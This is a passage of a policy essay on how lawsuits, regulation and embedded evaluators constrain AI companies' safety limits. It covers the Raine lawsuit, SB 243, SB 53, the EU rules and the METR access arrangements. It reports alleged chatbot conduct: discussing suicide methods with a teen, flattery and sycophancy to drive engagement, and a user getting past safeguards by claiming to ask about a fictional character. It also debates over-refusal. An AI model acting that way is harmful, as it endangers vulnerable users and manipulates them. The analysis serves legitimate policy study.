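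A company could reduce this effect by writing down what safety staff may tell an outside evaluator and having someone other than their managers investigate alleged breaches. Staff would then know in advance what they could safely discuss, and it would be easier to tell whether someone was fired for leaking or for objecting.

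## Which laws and outside checks can keep limits in place?

Managers can overrule or dismiss employees who defend a safety limit, but laws and outside checks put pressure on the managers. Lawsuits can make a company pay for harm, and rules that apply to all companies can stop its rivals from offering what it refuses to offer. Data rules restrict what the company may learn from users, and disclosure rules let outsiders see when a limit weakens. Lawsuits and child-safety laws probably give everyday limits in chat products the most protection currently, because disclosure rules and outside evaluators focus on catastrophic risks.

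### The case over Adam Raine

The best-known lawsuit over a chatbot is partly about a limit that OpenAI changed. Adam Raine, a student in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon telling it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August.

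The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, discouraged him from letting his family see a warning sign, and offered to draft a suicide note. It makes seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

The complaint also describes two changes to ChatGPT's written rules. When ChatGPT launched in 2022, it was supposed to refuse outright if someone asked about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the company allegedly told the model to give these users a space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it alledgedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of prohibited content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than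 300 a day by April.

In October 2025, the family's lawyers added an allegation that OpenAI made these changes to increase engagement. TIME (2025) reported that this changed their theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It told the court that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he found information elsewhere, got around the safeguards by pretending to ask about a fictional character, and broke the terms of use.

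If the family is right about the rules, it looks like OpenAI weakened its safety limits, unless it had evidence that the new rules protected people better. It may have had some, since a flat refusal can leave a desperate person alone. Someone answering a crisis line wouldn't hang up, but they would also refuse to discuss suicide methods, and the complaint alleges that ChatGPT discussed them at length. The rise in Adam's messages doesn't show whether the new rules were less safe, because a boy in growing distress might have written more under any rule.

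Internal documents would be much better evidence. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records of what its staff measured before changing a rule and what they expected to happen. Hardly anyone outside the company can get this information any other way.

The Raines' case has moved slowly. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with 11 other cases against OpenAI and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping, which the Raines opposed. By December 1, 2026, the group included 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The Raines' case is still pending, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT before any jury had considered whether its design was defective.

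### What lawsuits can and can't do

A plaintiff in California can win a design-defect claim without proving that the company was careless. Under one of the state's two tests, the plaintiff must show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors can consider whether a safer design was practical. In the Raines' case, they might compare GPT-4o with a version that kept talking about Adam's feelings but refused to discuss suicide methods.

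Courts first have to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case over the death of a 14-year-old who used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida let design-defect and failure-to-warn claims go ahead in May 2025. The case settled before the court decided whether those claims were justified. Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling decided. Mondaq describes the product question as still open, while Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) says the court treated the chatbot as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

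Companies can also argue that Section 230 protects them, as social media companies did. A California judge rejected that defense again before the Los Angeles trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). In February 2026, another judge tentatively rejected TikTok's version of it (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *California’s TikTok Child Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Judge*). The defense is probably weaker for a chatbot, because the company's own model generates the text.

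Even successful lawsuits usually make a company pay for only part of the harm. Suppose a third of the people a chatbot harms sue, and half of those recover their full losses. The company then pays for a sixth of the harm. To make it pay for all of the harm, courts would have to award six times the loss in each successful case. Punitive damages can close some of this gap, so whether the Raines can prove intent matters for other cases too.

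Another objection is that liability encourages over-refusal. A company that fears lawsuits might program its chatbot to end every conversation about sadness, and the people who lose a useful conversation are unlikely to sue. The California test partly addresses this objection because it counts a design's benefits as well as its dangers. But a company setting limits may still worry more about one terrible case than about thousands of slightly worse conversations.

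Some newer suits concern people who never used the product. In April 2026, Edelson PC (2026) filed seven cases over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The complaints allege that OpenAI's safety staff identified the shooter as a threat eight months before the attack and urged the company to notify the police, but that its leaders overruled them and only deactivated the account. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologized. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

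These cases could have more effect than the Raines' case on limits that protect strangers, because a company has little commercial reason to keep such limits. If courts find that the company owes strangers no duty, it will continue to bear little of the harm they suffer.

A court can also impose a limit directly. A woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan threats against her asked a San Francisco judge to keep him off it. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and the judge ordered the company to keep it locked for several weeks, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. This is a quick way to protect one person from a known user, but the woman had to discover the danger herself.

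State governments can sue without showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. Eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims that its products were safe. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement.

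A company can respond to lawsuits over misleading claims by promising less, without making its product any safer. These suits therefore work best alongside laws that require companies to publish their safety rules.

### One rule for every competitor

Suppose two companion apps each earn $10 million a year with strict age gates. If one drops its gate, it attracts teenagers from the other and earns $12 million, while its rival falls to $7 million. If both drop their gates, each earns $9 million, because neither gains an advantage and both face bad publicity. Each app therefore earns $2 million more by dropping its gate, whatever the other does, even though both would earn more if they both kept their gates than if they both dropped them.

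A law that requires the gate can change this if the expected penalty is more than $2 million. If the regulator catches one violator in ten, the penalty itself would have to be more than $20 million. With the law in place, a company that wants to keep its gate also has less reason to worry that its rival will undercut it.

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, was the first law of this kind to include detailed protections for minors. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not, for example, bots that only handle customer service. Operators must:

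- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise;
- publish and follow a procedure for preventing suicidal content and referring people at risk to crisis services;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours by default, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

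Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. It too requires a procedure for suicidal users, and it requires reminders every three hours for adults as well as children. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. A full year of that penalty is about $5.5 million, which would deter the app in the example only if its chance of paying were above roughly 37%. Neither law appears to have led to a public penalty yet.

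These laws require little. The average participant in the study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab chatted far too briefly to see a three-hour reminder. The heaviest users, who may need the reminder most, would see it, but they can dismiss it. Earlier drafts of SB 243 would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep their chatbots from encouraging more engagement or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals. Legislators removed that provision, so an app can comply with the law and still try to keep users from leaving by hinting at a secret each time they say goodbye.

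The protections for minors also apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. Another California law, due to take effect in January 2027, should help by requiring operating systems and app stores to send apps a signal of the user's age range. An operator that receives this signal can't easily claim ignorance.

### Over-refusal and large companies

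A rule that applies to every company can also make a bad limit harder to change. If every company must refuse the same harmless requests, users can't switch to a competitor that answers them, and no company can show that a looser rule is safe.

A law that penalizes missed crises but not false alarms makes companies more likely to flag users who aren't at risk. Suppose 1,500 of a million users are at risk of suicide. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else finds 1,350 people at risk and wrongly flags about 10,000 others. If the company makes it more sensitive, so that it catches 95% but wrongly flags 5%, it finds 75 more people at risk and wrongly flags about 40,000 more.

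Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens next. SB 243 requires only a referral, and giving forty thousand people a hotline number they don't need does little harm. Ending their conversations would be much worse, since some of them might be grieving a friend or writing a novel.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised a similar objection in October 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064. The bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. Newsom feared that it could amount to a total ban for minors, because no company can guarantee that a chatbot will never cause such harms. Supporters could reply that a ban is reasonable until companies know how to prevent them. Lawmakers can avoid some of this dispute by requiring a particular safeguard instead of a harmless chatbot, and reviewing that safeguard after a few years.

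Rules that apply to every company may also favor large ones. An age-checking system that costs $2 million a year would be a negligible expense for Google but would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $5 million in sales. Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that applying the same refusal rules to all models could also raise the market share of proprietary models.

Exempting small companies solves that problem, but it could also exempt PolyBuzz and Talkie, which did worst in the audit of goodbyes and are much smaller than OpenAI. It might be better for regulators to supply free tests and standard age-checking tools, so that small companies can meet the same minimum standards more cheaply.

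### What European law reaches

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has barred companies from selling or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

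The first ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, so it is hard to use against ordinary engagement design. Few regulators would see significant harm in a companion app that responds to a goodbye by hinting that it has one more thing to say. Doing this every night to a lonely teenager who then doesn't sleep might qualify, but someone would have to show the pattern. The ban may affect companies more by making their lawyers cautious than by leading to frequent fines.

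The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, lists harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. This partly restores a check that OpenAI dropped when it removed persuasion from its own framework. But the code addresses manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that uses flattery to persuade one man to leave his wife. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine these developers.

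The Digital Services Act deals more directly with engagement. It bars online platforms from designing their interfaces to deceive or manipulate users. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess how their design could harm minors, mental health and other public interests, and then reduce those risks. They must do this before introducing features likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Independent auditors check their compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide revenue.

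The Commission has begun to use these powers. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the site's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts were genuine. In February 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law by not doing enough about the addictive effects of infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and its personalized feed, which are features that drive use of the app. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

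The law's coverage of chatbots is less clear. Its rules for platforms apply to services that spread users' content to the public, which a private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't do. ChatGPT's search feature may count as a search engine, and OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for it in 2025, far above the threshold. Even if the Commission regulates ChatGPT as a search engine, it may have to argue about whether conversations that don't search the web are part of that service.

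### What a company may learn from users

Rules about data affect how much a company can learn from each exchange with a user. If a rule actually prevented that learning, the company would have one less reason to loosen its limits on use.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to have a legal basis for training on personal chats. That basis can be the user's consent or the company's "legitimate interest". Legitimate interest lets the company train without asking first if its reasons outweigh the user's rights, though the user can object. In December 2024, European regulators accepted that legitimate interest could cover some AI training. They also wrote that authorities may order a company to delete a model it developed with unlawfully used data.

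Italy's data protection authority fined the company behind Replika €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for using people's data and had not effectively checked their ages. It opened a separate investigation into how the company trained its model.

The United States has no general law of this kind, but a federal law on children's privacy, COPPA, requires a parent's consent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. Under rules that companies had to follow by April 2026, a company needs a parent's separate consent before it gives a child's data to someone else to train AI, and it may not keep the data indefinitely. The law would not have covered Adam Raine, who was 16. It also generally applies only if a service is aimed at children or knows that a user is a child, so a company can again benefit from not knowing its users' ages.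 A proposed class action, filed the day before the states' lawsuits, accuses OpenAI of acquiring children's data unlawfully.

Consent rules have a larger gap, because they cover training data but don't stop a company from using an A/B test to choose between versions. They might have reduced the use of thumbs-up ratings in the reward for OpenAI's HH update, but they would not have affected the final comparison between versions.

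### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can make a company delete models it built with unlawfully obtained data, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping their photos after they closed their accounts.

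The next year, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to destroy models built with data from Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. It also paid a $1.5 million fine. If such a model were worth $20 million to its owner, a company that expected only the fine would still expect a large profit, but not if it also expected to lose the model.

One objection is that such an order would be wildly disproportionate for a large chatbot. If only a thousandth of the training data were unlawful chats, deleting the whole model because of them would punish hundreds of millions of users. The threat of deletion also wouldn't deter companies much if regulators would never carry it out.

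A regulator could issue a narrower order. Companies train their models in stages, so the regulator could require a company to go back to the last version trained before it used the unlawful data. It could also order the company to delete a scoring model that learned from users' reactions, like the one Meta built to predict heart reactions. The chatbot would keep what it had already learned from the scores, but the company could no longer use the scoring model to train the next version. The Commission's deletion orders so far have involved much simpler products, so it is unclear how well such an order would work for a chatbot.

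### The FTC's questions about engagement

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they make money from engagement, test for harm before and after a release, enforce age limits, and use personal information from conversations.

Few other official inquiries have covered profit and safety together. If a company answered fully, FTC staff could see whether it had tested how its chatbot handles self-harm and, if so, whether the version that kept teenagers talking longest also did worst on that test.

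But the Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its orders can produce information, a public report or leads for a later case, but they can't make a company restore a limit. The Commission does not appear to have published findings from the inquiry. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020, and its staff report came out in September 2024. At that pace, a report on companion chatbots would appear in mid-2029, after the companies will have replaced their models many times.

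### Making changes public

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, adds similar duties, due to take effect in January 2027.

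Of the requirements in these laws, the duty to give reasons is the closest to a direct test of whether limits are eroding. A company can still loosen its rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause, but it must explain the change publicly. Outsiders can also compare a company's conduct with its published rules. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without protections that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the protections applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods.

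That dispute shows a weakness in the law, which gives companies a reason to write vague rules because they must follow the ones they publish. Lawmakers could also require companies to publish measurable results, such as how often a model complies with a fixed set of dangerous requests.

SB 53 also covers only catastrophic risks, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it leaves out flattery, most age gates and most refusals. The law also applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train one year will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ the next, so a new company could eventually build an equally dangerous model without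 being covered.

SB 243 will give the state some information about everyday limits, because from July 2027 operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. If an operator's referrals fell from 50,000 to 30,000, its users might be doing better, fewer people might be using the app, or the operator might have made its crisis detector less sensitive. The state would need the number of users and the detector's error rates to know which.

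### Evaluators inside the companies

Published documents show only what a company chooses to write down. In October 2026 Anthropic tried a more intrusive arrangement, described in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

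OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication.

METR's first results suggest that this access is useful. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It also publicly criticized an Anthropic risk report for understating the acceleration, which a company that could veto reports might have prevented.

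The redactions were less reassuring because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the evidence could help other developers go faster, is plausible, but readers now have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the support for it. One possible remedy is to let a government agency see the unredacted version, as bank regulators see what their examiners find.

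The comparison with bank examiners is also limited because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers, employees may also be wary of talking to an evaluator, even one who works on site.

None of the five arrangements is publicly known to cover engagement metrics or how the company decides what its model should refuse. METR's published work at Anthropic is about the speed of AI research. Evaluators who look for deception might notice some kinds of flattery, but they would not necessarily learn that a product team chose the flattering version because more users came back.

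Checking for that would require different access. An evaluator could follow each proposed release, see its A/B test results, and run the old and new versions on the same secret set of harmful and harmless requests. If the new version brought back 1% more users but refused only 80% of the harmful requests, down from 95%, the evaluator could ask the company before release for evidence that the danger had fallen.
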